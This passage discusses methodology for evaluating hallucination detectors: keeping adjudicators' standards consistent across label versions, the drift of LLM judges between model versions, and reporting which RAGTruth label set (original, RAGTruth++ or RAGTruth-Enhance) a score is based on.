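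The new judgments must also follow the same standard as the old ones. If later adjudicators are stricter, they will confirm more of the new detector's flags than the first group would have. The builder can test for this by mixing the new flags with sections that earlier adjudicators judged and sections that nobody flagged. If the new group labels many of the old sections differently, the builder should have one group judge both the old and new flags before comparing detectors. Mixing also keeps adjudicators from assuming that every section came from the new detector.

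An LLM judge can change too when its developer updates the model. Nelson and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4.1 throughout and recommend judging a sample again if the model changes. Even the fixed version wasn't perfectly consistent, giving the same grade 93% to 96% of the time when they repeated 1,000 judgments on each of three datasets.

Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which version of the labels they used. The record for each version should list the detectors and annotators that contributed to the pool, the number of confirmed errors, the adjudicators' instructions and any LLM judge used. "RAGTruth" alone could now mean the original labels, RAGTruth++ or RAGTruth-Enhance. A commercial detector from Vectara has an F1 of 0.42 on RAGTruth++ and 0.72 on RAGTruth-Enhance, but the two datasets differ in the responses they cover as well as in their labels.
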